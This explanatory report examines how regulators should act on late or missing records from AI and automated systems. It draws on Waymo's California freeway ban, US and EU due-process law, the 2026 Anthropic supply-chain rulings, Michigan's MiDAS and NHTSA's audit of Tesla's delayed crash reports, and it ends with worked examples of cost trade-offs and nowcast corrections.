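| 9 November | Three more cars drive through coned-off roadworks |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
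| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed lanes, covering about 4,500 vehicles |

The DMV had plenty of evidence about these incidents. Waymo reported the events of 9 November to NHTSA, and police witnessed the incident on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The DMV could therefore act within six days of the Burlingame incident without drawing any conclusion from a missing record. The public learned of the order only on 17 November.

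None of the 11 closed-lane incidents injured anyone, but that is weak evidence that a severe injury was not substantially likely. If each incident had the same, independent chance of injuring someone, 11 without an injury would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 24%. People were working in some of those lanes, and the cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of repairs.

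### Why the city streets stayed open

The restriction covers driverless operation and driverless testing on freeways. Waymo can still use California's other streets, and it told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

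The DMV could impose a narrow restriction because it knew where the problem was. When a record is missing, a regulator often cannot tell which roads, hours or vehicles are dangerous, so it has to choose between restricting too much and restricting the wrong thing. If Waymo had failed to send its collision reports, a freeway ban would have made little sense unless the missing reports concerned freeways.

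Even this restriction could cost Waymo business. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that airport trips are a huge part of Waymo's potential business and are much less attractive on surface streets. He still welcomed the decision as firmer than regulators' earlier ones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) adds that longer routes could make Waymo's rides less competitive with Uber's and Lyft's.

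A more serious objection is that the restriction might cause injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. This is a strong argument against stopping the whole service, but a weaker one against restricting freeway driving, because the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles with passengers and its freeway service was only a year old. The figure is also weak evidence about safety at roadworks, where the known fault occurs and where workers, rather than passengers, are most at risk.

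The DMV's rules allow it to suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall of its driving system, so after 19 November it could also have taken the recalled cars off city streets. It does not appear to have used this power. This restraint is sensible, partly because the recall system depends on companies reporting their own defects. If every honest recall took a whole fleet off the road, companies would have a strong reason to understate defects.

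### What Waymo has to prove

The incidents triggered the restriction, which lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It will then review the repairs and decide whether freeway driving can resume.

Waymo's updated recall report shows that every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Even if accurate, that record proves only that Waymo installed the software, not that the software was effective. The same problem arose with school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped buses, because most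 of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Showing that a repair works takes much longer. The 11 cars that entered closed lanes between 1 October and mid-November may represent as few as seven incidents, if each group of three counts as one. Seven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November is about one every six days. If incidents occur at random, Waymo would need about 17 days without one, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. It would need about 171 such days to show that the rate had fallen by 90%.

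The restriction stops the driving that would ordinarily give Waymo that evidence. Tests with a specialist behind the wheel can provide some of it, as long as Waymo counts every time the specialist has to keep the car out of a closed lane. Simulations and staged roadworks can present far more closures per mile than normal traffic. But the cars would have to encounter the kinds of closure that the June repair failed to handle, and someone other than Waymo should probably choose some of them.

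The DMV also has no deadline for deciding whether a restricted company has fixed its cars, although it must tell a permit applicant within 30 business days whether an application is incomplete. A slow review would keep Waymo off freeways, however good its evidence is. The DMV could reduce the effect of a delay by restoring freeway access in stages. It could, for instance, start with routes and hours that have no planned roadworks, and end each stage automatically if a car enters a closed lane.

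On 20 November, Waymo was still developing its remedy, so it had no finished repair to show the DMV. By early December, no one had reported that the DMV had lifted the restriction.

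## Notice, hearing and the burden of proof

California's DMV must normally give a driverless-car company 30 days' written notice before it acts on a late report, but it can stop the cars at once if they pose an imminent hazard. For other permissions, federal and EU law similarly ordinarily require the authority to tell the holder what is wrong and consider the reply before acting, but allow it to act first and consider the reply afterwards in an emergency.

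US lawyers call this duty due process. The Constitution imposes it on federal and state governments when they take away someone's life, liberty or property, and a licence someone already holds usually counts as property. The duty does not bind private companies, so if the retailer cuts off its refund agent, the agent's vendor is entitled only to whatever notice its contract provides.

Suppose a company delivers parcels with AI-piloted drones under a federal licence that requires it to send the regulator a flight log every day. The logs are now ten days overdue.

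### Who has a right to a hearing

The drone operator has the clearest right to notice and a hearing, because it holds the licence. The developer of the piloting software usually has no such right, even if it loses its best customer, because it holds no licence. That changes if the government publicly brands the developer a danger and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Courts call this combination "stigma-plus". In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced it to a 1971 case about a law under which officials posted the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor.

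People who rely on the service have the weakest claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a Philadelphia nursing home wanted a hearing before the government cut off the home's public funding, which would probably have forced them to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government was acting against the home and their loss was indirect. By the same reasoning, a patient who receives insulin by drone could not demand a hearing before the regulator grounds the fleet.

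This seems unsatisfactory, since the patient may have more at stake than the company. The operator can describe its customers' losses in its own defence, but it may not know the extent of those losses. A regulator could ask the hospitals and pharmacies that use the drones about these losses before it decides whether to ground the whole fleet or only part of it.

### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

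The standard US test comes from a dispute over disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability was over, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disagreed in writing, but the agency ended his benefits. He could have had a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped.

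Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes:

1. The private interest that the official action will affect.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that additional safeguards would take.

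Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so Powell assumed that most recipients could manage without them for longer than people on welfare, who have a right to a hearing before their benefits stop. The decision usually depended on doctors' reports, which are easy to assess on paper, and the agency already let recipients see its evidence and respond to it. If benefits continued until a hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the government would recover little of the money it paid to people who turned out not to qualify.

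Powell acknowledged that a final decision could take more than a year. In the meantime, according to Justice Brennan's dissent, a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed, a kind of loss that back pay does not reverse.

### Applying the factors to overdue logs

The drone operator's interest is weaker than Eldridge's in one respect, because a company with savings can survive a week without flying more easily than a family can survive without an income. It is stronger in another, because Eldridge would have received full back pay if he had won, whereas a regulator is unlikely to compensate the operator for a week of lost deliveries.

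The risk of error depends on what the regulator is trying to decide. It is even easier to decide whether a log has arrived than whether someone is disabled, and the operator can answer the question by emailing a delivery receipt or another copy, so an oral hearing would add little. It is much harder to decide whether the drones are dangerous, and a late log is weak evidence that they are. In the refund example, a late file raised the chance of a fault only to 7.5%. A regulator that grounded every operator with a late log on the grounds that its drones were dangerous would usually be wrong.

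The government's main interest is preventing accidents while the question is open. Sending an email to ask where the logs are takes almost no effort, and waiting a day for the reply usually adds little risk. So the three factors favour a short written exchange before a suspension, with a full hearing later if the two sides still disagree. The answer changes if there is separate evidence of danger, such as a crash.

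### When suspension may come first

The Supreme Court has allowed officials to suspend first and hold the hearing afterwards in three well-known cases.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a racehorse tested positive for a drug after a harness race in New York. Its trainer, John Barchi, said he knew nothing about the drug, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The state suspended his licence for 15 days. The Supreme Court held that New York did not need to hold a hearing before suspending him, because the test gave it good reason to act and officials had already let him give his side. But New York had set no deadline for a hearing after the suspension, and its racing board could take another 30 days to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court found this unconstitutional because the state had little reason to delay once it had suspended a trainer.

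In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the bank regulator, which then suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court unanimously upheld the suspension and the 90-day limit. It said that whether a delay is too long depends on the harm it does, the government's reason for it and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake.

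Police arrested Richard Homar, a campus police officer in Pennsylvania, during a drug raid and charged him with a felony. His university suspended him without pay the same day. Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week, but he had to wait more than three weeks after his arrest to give officials his side. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the university did not have to hear him before suspending him. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether he had been heard soon enough afterwards.

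In all three cases there was positive evidence of wrongdoing before the suspension: a drug test, an indictment or an arrest. An overdue log isn't evidence of that kind. The drone operator is more like a trainer whose horse's sample never reached the laboratory. If the regulator has only lateness to go on, these cases only weakly support suspending first, and a 90-day wait for a decision would be very hard to defend because the chance of a mistake is much higher.

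The cases also allow only a temporary loss. None of them lets an authority revoke a licence for good and hold the hearing later.

### The rules in US and EU statutes

Section 558(c) of the US Administrative Procedure Act applies when a federal agency seeks to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence. Before starting proceedings, the agency must give the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements".

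Under section 558(c), the drone operator can keep its licence if it demonstrates compliance by proving that it sent the logs on time, or achieves compliance by sending them now. The notice goes only to the licensee. The section requires agencies to have regard for other "adversely affected persons" only when they consider an application.

An agency can skip the notice if the conduct was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. It need not give a second chance to an operator that deliberately switched off its logging. The safety exception plainly covers drones that are crashing. "Public interest" is vague enough that an agency could try to use it for almost anything, so it helps if the agency has to invoke the exception in writing. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule for federal explosives licences, requires an official who relies on an exception to allege it in the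 notice. Otherwise the licensee gets 15 days to respond.

Under section 558(c), if a licensee applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity also stays in force past its expiry date until the agency decides. Under R-BED, however, a pending renewal does not extend a permission. A federal agency would probably need a statute that allows it to let an AI licence expire while a timely renewal application is pending.

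In the EU, when an authority orders corrective action under Article 79 of the AI Act, the company has the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance. Article 18 gives the company at least 10 working days to be heard before the authority takes a measure. The authority can skip this step only if the measure is too urgent to wait, because of health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

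| | Section 558(c) | Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is heard | The licence holder | The company concerned, which under the AI Act can be a provider or a deployer |
| Time to respond | No fixed minimum | At least 10 working days |
| What the authority must state | The facts or conduct behind the action | The exact grounds, the available remedies and their deadlines |
| When it may act first | Wilful conduct, or public health, interest or safety | Urgency, on grounds of health, safety or other protected interests |
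| After urgent action | No rule, but the Constitution generally requires a prompt hearing | A hearing as soon as possible and a prompt review |

The European timetable is slow when nothing is urgent. A company can have 10 working days to be heard and then up to 15 more to correct the problem, so five weeks may pass, not counting the evaluation, before the authority restricts anything. The European exception is also narrower in one respect, because wilful conduct alone does not cancel the right to be heard first.

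### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a claim.

In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, the side that proposes an order has the burden of proof unless another statute sets a different rule. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that this side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A company that applies for a licence therefore has to show that it qualifies, while an agency that wants to revoke a licence has to show why it should be revoked. A missing log can be enough to defeat an application but not enough to justify a revocation. A company whose provisional permission has lapsed is an applicant again and has to show that it qualifies.

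The result also depends on what the agency alleges. If it alleges that the drones are unsafe, a 7.5% chance of a fault falls far short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If it alleges that the operator broke a licence condition by not filing logs, it can prove that in minutes. An agency that wants to rely on missing records should make filing them a condition of the licence and charge the operator only with breaking that condition. The penalty should also fit the charge. Failing to file a log may justify a fine or a restriction, but a finding that the operator flew dangerously needs evidence about the flights.

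An operator cannot easily answer the charge that one of its drones may have made an illegal flight that nobody logged. As in Zhao's lemma, its records would look the same whether or not the flight happened. A specific allegation is much easier to answer. If the regulator says that a drone crossed a school playground at about 14:00 on 3 May, the operator can produce battery records, delivery receipts or the location of every drone at that time. So the regulator should have to name a time, place or type of flight before the operator has to disprove anything.

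Once other evidence points to a violation, a presumption can reasonably shift the burden of proof. New York presumed that a trainer was responsible for a drugged horse unless the trainer showed otherwise, but only after a test had found the drug. Similarly, if radar shows a drone over a playground and the operator has no log for that hour, it seems fair to make the operator explain, because the operator controlled the drone and had a duty to keep the log. Courts can also infer that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, though they usually require some fault on that party's part.

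Janssen adds that a log which lacks the necessary categories and links between events "can raise a suspicion, but it cannot establish the finding". This suggests that a well-founded suspicion can justify a short suspension, as it did for Barchi, but that the operator should get its licence back if the regulator still has only a suspicion at the full hearing.

### When someone else lost the log

Suppose the drone operator sent its logs through a cloud company, which deleted them by mistake. The operator has not acted wilfully, so under section 558(c) it should normally get notice and a chance to comply. But it can't deliver logs that no longer exist, so it can comply only by logging future flights properly, perhaps with a second copy sent straight to the regulator.

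Whoever lost the logs, the regulator cannot check the flights, so it may still have a reason to restrict them. It should describe the restriction as a precaution, not a penalty, and lift it once new logs provide enough evidence of how the drones fly. Revoking the licence as punishment would make little sense unless the operator chose an obviously unreliable supplier or ignored earlier losses.

The operator's position is stronger if the regulator lost the logs. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), a worker complained to an Illinois commission that his employer had dismissed him because of a disability. State law required the commission to hold a meeting within 120 days, but it mistakenly scheduled the meeting five days late. The Illinois courts held that this ended his claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the state's own error had destroyed his right to be heard and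 he could have done nothing about it.

The case was about a lost claim rather than a licence, but its reasoning also applies well to licences. A regulator should not be able to hold a gap in the records against an operator if the regulator caused the gap. In practice, the operator will first have to show that the regulator received the logs, so it should insist on a signed receipt for each one. Without receipts, it is hard to tell whether the regulator lost a log or the operator never sent it.

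### The Anthropic rulings

Two US courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the government had to hear an AI company before acting against it. The dispute was about contract terms, not late records. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In March the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which shut it out of defence contracts.

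On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applying the *Mathews* factors, ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Anthropic had known that the department disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit. The department had warned in its memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it. The court concluded that the company could readily have corrected this misunderstanding if asked. It also found no urgency, partly because the department decides when to deploy any new version.

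That ruling covered one of the statutes. On 25 September, a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority concluded that the Secretary of War "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that criticises the decision, reports that the majority excused the lack of prior process because national security required speed, and that the majority noted that war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

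The courts also seem to differ on when a skipped procedural step matters. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the D.C. majority as finding that earlier process "would not have affected" the decision. The California court, discussing its own statute's procedures, would excuse an error only if it clearly did not affect the outcome. California's stricter test seems better for missing records, because an official who has already suspended someone will nearly always believe that a reply would have changed nothing.

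On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant the request. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force until the court decides.

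### Secret evidence

A regulator may not want to reveal some of its evidence, such as an employee's tip or the output of a monitoring method that operators could learn to evade. The California court took its rule on withholding evidence from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from August 2026 about a company that the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". Under that rule, the government can withhold classified material, but unless there is a specific need for urgency, it must give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and allow at least a written rebuttal.

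This protects a company less when the decisive evidence is secret. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), another US appeals court suggested providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. The EU's Court of Justice went further for individuals in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), ruling that a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds must be told at least the essence of the case against him.

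For AI systems, a summary of the evidence will often be enough, because the holder needs to know what the authority thinks happened but usually not how it found out. The drone regulator can say that it has evidence of an unlogged flight near the playground at 14:00 without mentioning the employee who reported it. If even that would identify the employee, someone independent should examine the evidence before the regulator relies on it, because the operator can't.

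### When software revokes access first

From 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding without human review. The state then demanded repayment and heavy penalties. It later reviewed more than 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue their due process claims against officials.

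MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of fraud, although most people had probably not seen the question. Software that revokes an AI agent's access when a log is late could make the same mistake if it reports "violation" instead of "log not received".

An automatic stop can still be reasonable if it is temporary and a person reviews it soon. The notice should go out with the stop, to an address that someone monitors. It should name the missing record and the period it covers, explain how to restore access, and name a person with the power to restore it. When the California DMV suspended Cruise, it told the company the same day what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement. Software can send such a notice within seconds, and it can restore access itself if the log arrives and passes the usual checks.

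Few laws give a business a right to a hearing when its AI agent loses access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints about certain account suspensions for at least six months after the decision, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. But it only covers suspensions over illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms, so a seller whose agent lost access because of a late log probably couldn't use it. The seller would need a similar right in its contract.

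Reversal rates on appeal can also mislead anyone judging such a system. The parties in *Mathews* cited rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. Suppose software revokes access 1,000 times, 60 holders appeal and 35 win. The reversal rate is 58% of appeals but 3.5% of all revocations, and neither figure is the error rate. Many of the 940 who did not appeal may have had good cases, and some of the 35 may have won only because a missing log turned up later. To estimate the error rate, the operator would have to review a random sample of all 1,000 revocations.

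### What speed and process cost

Holding a hearing before suspension lets a dangerous system run longer, while holding it afterwards leaves harmless systems idle. The drone regulator can compare these errors using a hypothetical case in which grounding the fleet costs the operator $20,000 a day and a fault would cost $100,000 a day in injuries and damage. In this case, a fleet with a late log has a 7.5% chance of a fault, and a full hearing takes ten days.

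If the regulator grounds the fleet until the hearing, the expected cost of grounding sound drones is 0.925 × $20,000 × 10 = $185,000. If it lets the fleet fly, the expected cost of the fault is 0.075 × $100,000 × 10 = $75,000.

The regulator could also give the operator one day to reply in writing before deciding whether the drones may fly until the full hearing. Suppose the reply shows whether a general outage delayed everyone's logs. As in the refund example, outages account for 400 of every 535 late logs, and the chance of a fault is 1% in those cases and 27% in the others. The regulator lets the drones fly if there was an outage and grounds them if there wasn't.

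| Procedure | Cost of errors if a fault costs $100,000 a day | If it costs $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the fleet until a hearing on day 10 | $185,000 | $185,000 |
| Let it fly until a hearing on day 10 | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| Let it fly for one day, then act on the reply | **$48,000** | $176,000 |
| Ground it for one day, then act on the reply | $59,000 | **$119,000** |

Whether to suspend first depends on how much damage a fault would do. But in both columns, the best procedure has somebody read the operator's reply within a day. Even with the more dangerous fault, a ten-day wait for a first answer adds $66,000 to the cost of grounding the fleet. This supports the Supreme Court's emphasis in *Barchi* on a prompt hearing after the suspension.

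The calculation assumes the regulator can check the reply, for example by asking other operators whether their logs were late too. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would claim an outage. The calculation also measures injuries and lost revenue on the same scale. A regulator that thinks injuries matter more can use a higher figure for the fault, which favours grounding the fleet first.

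Notice also gives a dishonest operator time to destroy evidence, as the Alabama lawyer did with his ChatGPT history. The regulator can prevent this without grounding the fleet by ordering the operator and its cloud company to preserve every log immediately, and by taking its own copy of whatever exists. Such an order puts very little burden on an honest operator, so there is hardly any reason to hold a hearing first.

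## Reviewing past conduct when late records arrive

The gateway's missing files reach the retailer at 15:30, half an hour after the head of payments cut the refund limit to €20. They cover the seven hours of refunds that only the agent's own log had recorded until then.

Retrospective review means examining past conduct, and past permission decisions, after the event. For the refund files it has four steps:

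1. Store every entry with its event time and its arrival time, and leave the existing entries as they are.
2. Rerun each check that the new entries affect, using the limits in force at their event times.
3. Correct every count that included the missing period, and show the old figure beside the new one.
4. Reopen any permission decision that would have been different with the files in hand.

The second step may have to include days after the hours that the files cover. Suppose the retailer allows each customer three refunds a week. A late entry for a Monday refund can mean that Thursday's refund, which passed the check at the time, was the customer's fourth, so the retailer has to rerun the weekly check for the later days too.

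A small late file can also change the outcome of a permission decision. Suppose the retailer renews the agent's permission each month if no more than 0.5% of refunds were wrong. In November it found six errors in 2,000 refunds, or 0.3%, and renewed the permission. A late file then adds 200 refunds with seven errors, which brings the total to 13 errors in 2,200 refunds, or 0.59%. That rate is above the limit, so the retailer has to reopen the renewal. If the file had contained only two errors, the rate would have been 0.36% and the renewal would stand.

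A reopened decision may still stand, since engineers may have repaired the fault in the meantime. Decisions should also be reopened when late records are favorable. If the 15:30 files show no errors, the €20 limit is no longer justified, and the head of payments should restore the previous limit that afternoon.

### Judging the decision and judging the system

In the earlier case, the retailer let the agent run and the files then showed 40 duplicate refunds. The agent was clearly faulty, but the supervisor who let it run did not necessarily make a bad decision.

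A reviewer should judge the agent on everything known now, and the supervisor on what the supervisor knew or could easily have found out at the time. The supervisor could not have seen the duplicates in the gateway's log, but could have phoned the gateway. Not knowing about the duplicates is therefore no excuse for a supervisor who didn't call.

| | The files show no fault | The files show 40 duplicates |
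|---|---|---|
| The decision was reasonable | Carry on | Repair the agent, but don't blame the supervisor |
| The decision was careless | Correct the supervisor or the rule, although no harm resulted | Repair the agent, and correct the supervisor or the rule |

Reviewers tend to miss careless decisions that did no harm, because nothing prompts them to look. They also tend to be too hard on reasonable decisions that turned out badly, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it.

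In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it much more likely than those told nothing did. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, three quarters of the people deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a city paying for precautions. Most of those told that the flood had happened judged the decision not to take precautions negligent.

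The retailer can reduce the bias by giving a second reviewer only the entries that had arrived by 15:00 and asking for a decision before revealing the rest. It also helps if the supervisor wrote down the estimated chance of a fault, because nobody can then misremember a 7.5% chance as an obvious fault.

Reviewers can still use outcomes to check an estimate when there are many of them. If the retailer estimates a 7.5% chance of a fault each time a file is late, about eight of 100 such days should turn out to have had a fault. If 20 did, the estimate was too low, even if each decision looked sensible by itself.

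### Tesla's late crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports on driver-assistance systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that reached the agency several months or more after the crashes. For most of them, the order in force at the time required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused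 the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

The deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so a report can arrive a year after the crash and still be on time. Whether Tesla broke the order depends on when it learned of each crash, and Tesla holds most of the evidence about that. If a car transmitted its crash data but Tesla's search failed to find them, Tesla could argue that it had no notice until it fixed the search. A regulator that accepted this argument would give companies less reason to keep their searches working.

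NHTSA followed up with a letter on 10 October, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Among other things, it told Tesla to provide:

- the date on which it first received notice of each crash, and the reasons for the delay
- a chronology of system outages since 12 August 2021 that may have affected reporting, with the cause of each and the reports affected
- confirmation that it had finished searching "older data", which its reporting process had missed, or a list of what remained
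- any source of data for which its reporting might still be incomplete
- its reason for not reporting a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had described

The chronology is a good test of Tesla's explanation, which fits if the late reports concern crashes during known outages but doesn't account for a late report from a month with no outage. The last two requests deal with crashes that nobody has reported, which an audit that starts from the reports themselves would miss. PBS also lists possible unknown crashes among the audit's subjects.

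Tesla had until 21 November to answer. It could request an extension, but it still had to send whatever it had by the original date.

According to the letter, failing to answer fully and on time could bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Claims Journal reports that the same amounts apply to breaches of the crash-reporting order itself. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as separate violations in one series, the total would grow by $3.4 million a day and reach the maximum after 41 days. After that, further delay would not increase the fine, which is a weakness when reports are several months late.

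Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed the audit among five open federal investigations of Tesla in late April 2026. No one had reported its closure by early December.

The audit did not concern Tesla's permission to operate. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, subject to oversight by NHTSA, so Tesla had no federal permit that the agency could suspend over late reports. Besides the fines, the letter mentioned a possible court order and other, unnamed remedies. NHTSA can also require a recall, but only with evidence of a defect in the cars or a breach of the safety standards, and a report's lateness is not evidence of either.

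### What the delays may have cost

One of the late reports on the audit's list is also part of a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In October 2024, NHTSA connected it with three other crash reports. All four crashes happened in sun glare, fog or dust, and one killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). Had the late report arrived sooner, the agency might have noticed the pattern sooner, though it would still have needed the other three reports.

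The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency does not claim that the two events are connected, though the timing suggests it, and does not give the date on which Tesla received notice. Tesla found in its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes the agency had identified by then.

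In March 2026 NHTSA extended this investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. Tesla had told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so Tesla's crash records may be incomplete as well as late. In August NHTSA gave Tesla more time to submit part of its next set of answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

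Work on old records also takes time away from work on new ones. A third investigation concerns Full Self-Driving cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes. Tesla had to respond by 19 January 2026, but a week earlier it told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could get through about 300 a day. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that Tesla complained about having to respond to several investigations at once, including the audit of late reports. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February, and then to 9 March for video and vehicle data.

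At 300 records a day, Tesla would need 28 working days to finish the review, so the first extension was reasonable on Tesla's figures. But on 22 January, three days after the original deadline, Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin without a human supervisor. Electrek argues that those cars use the same software that NHTSA is investigating, and that the agency should press harder while Tesla is expanding its service. Under R-BED's rule, old evidence can support an existing permission but not a larger one. A similar rule would have let Tesla's existing cars keep driving while it finished the review, but postponed the new service.

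### Correcting a safety rate for late reports

A company knows its cars' mileage almost immediately but learns of some crashes much later. If it divides the crashes reported so far by the miles driven, its crash rate will look too low, especially for the most recent months.

Past delays can be used to correct this. The formula is:

estimated total = reports received so far / share of reports that normally arrive by this point

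If half of all reports normally arrive within a month, then 40 reports after one month imply an eventual total of 40 / 0.5 = 80. Statisticians call such an estimate of the present a nowcast. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate recent infections, and insurers use it to estimate accidents that customers have not yet claimed for.

Suppose a robotaxi company drives 20 million miles a month. In the past, half of its crash reports arrived within one month of the end of the month in which the crash happened, 80% within two months and all of them within three. On 30 November its records show:

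| Month of the crashes | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated total | Crashes per million miles, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 76 | 100% | 76 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| September | 64 | 80% | 80 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| October | 40 | 50% | 80 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the company had installed new software at the end of August, the uncorrected figures would suggest that the software had nearly halved the crash rate. The corrected figures show no improvement. A regulator that allowed a larger fleet because of the uncorrected rate would in effect be rewarding the company for reporting slowly.

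The estimate of 80 is uncertain even if the shares are right, because slightly more or less than half of the reports may have arrived by chance. With 40 reports, the 95% range is roughly 64 to 100. Earlier estimates are much less precise. If only 10% of reports arrive in the first week and eight have come in, the estimate is again 80, but the range is roughly 40 to 160. If no reports have arrived after a week, the formula gives zero, but there would be a 5% chance of this even if 28 crashes had happened, so a regulator shouldn't treat a first week without reports as evidence of safety.

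The company also has to measure past delays using only crashes old enough for late reports to have arrived. Any report about an October crash that it has received by 30 November arrived within two months, because no more time has passed. If it included those reports when calculating its usual delay, it would underestimate both the delay and the number of reports still outstanding. A table based on Tesla's filings would have to go back at least seven months, because the report on the fatal crash took that long.

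### When the correction fails

The method assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If the company repairs its data collection and 80% of reports now arrive within a month, 40 reports imply 50 crashes rather than 80. If an outage reduces the share to 20%, they imply 200. The outage chronology that NHTSA requested is also useful here because it lets an analyst treat the affected months separately.

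A change in reporting rules can also make past delays a poor guide to later ones. In 2025 NHTSA loosened its order, and reports of severe crashes are now due within five days and reports of less serious ones within a month, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. A batch of old reports can also look like a sudden wave of crashes, but only if a reviewer counts them by arrival date instead of the date of each crash.

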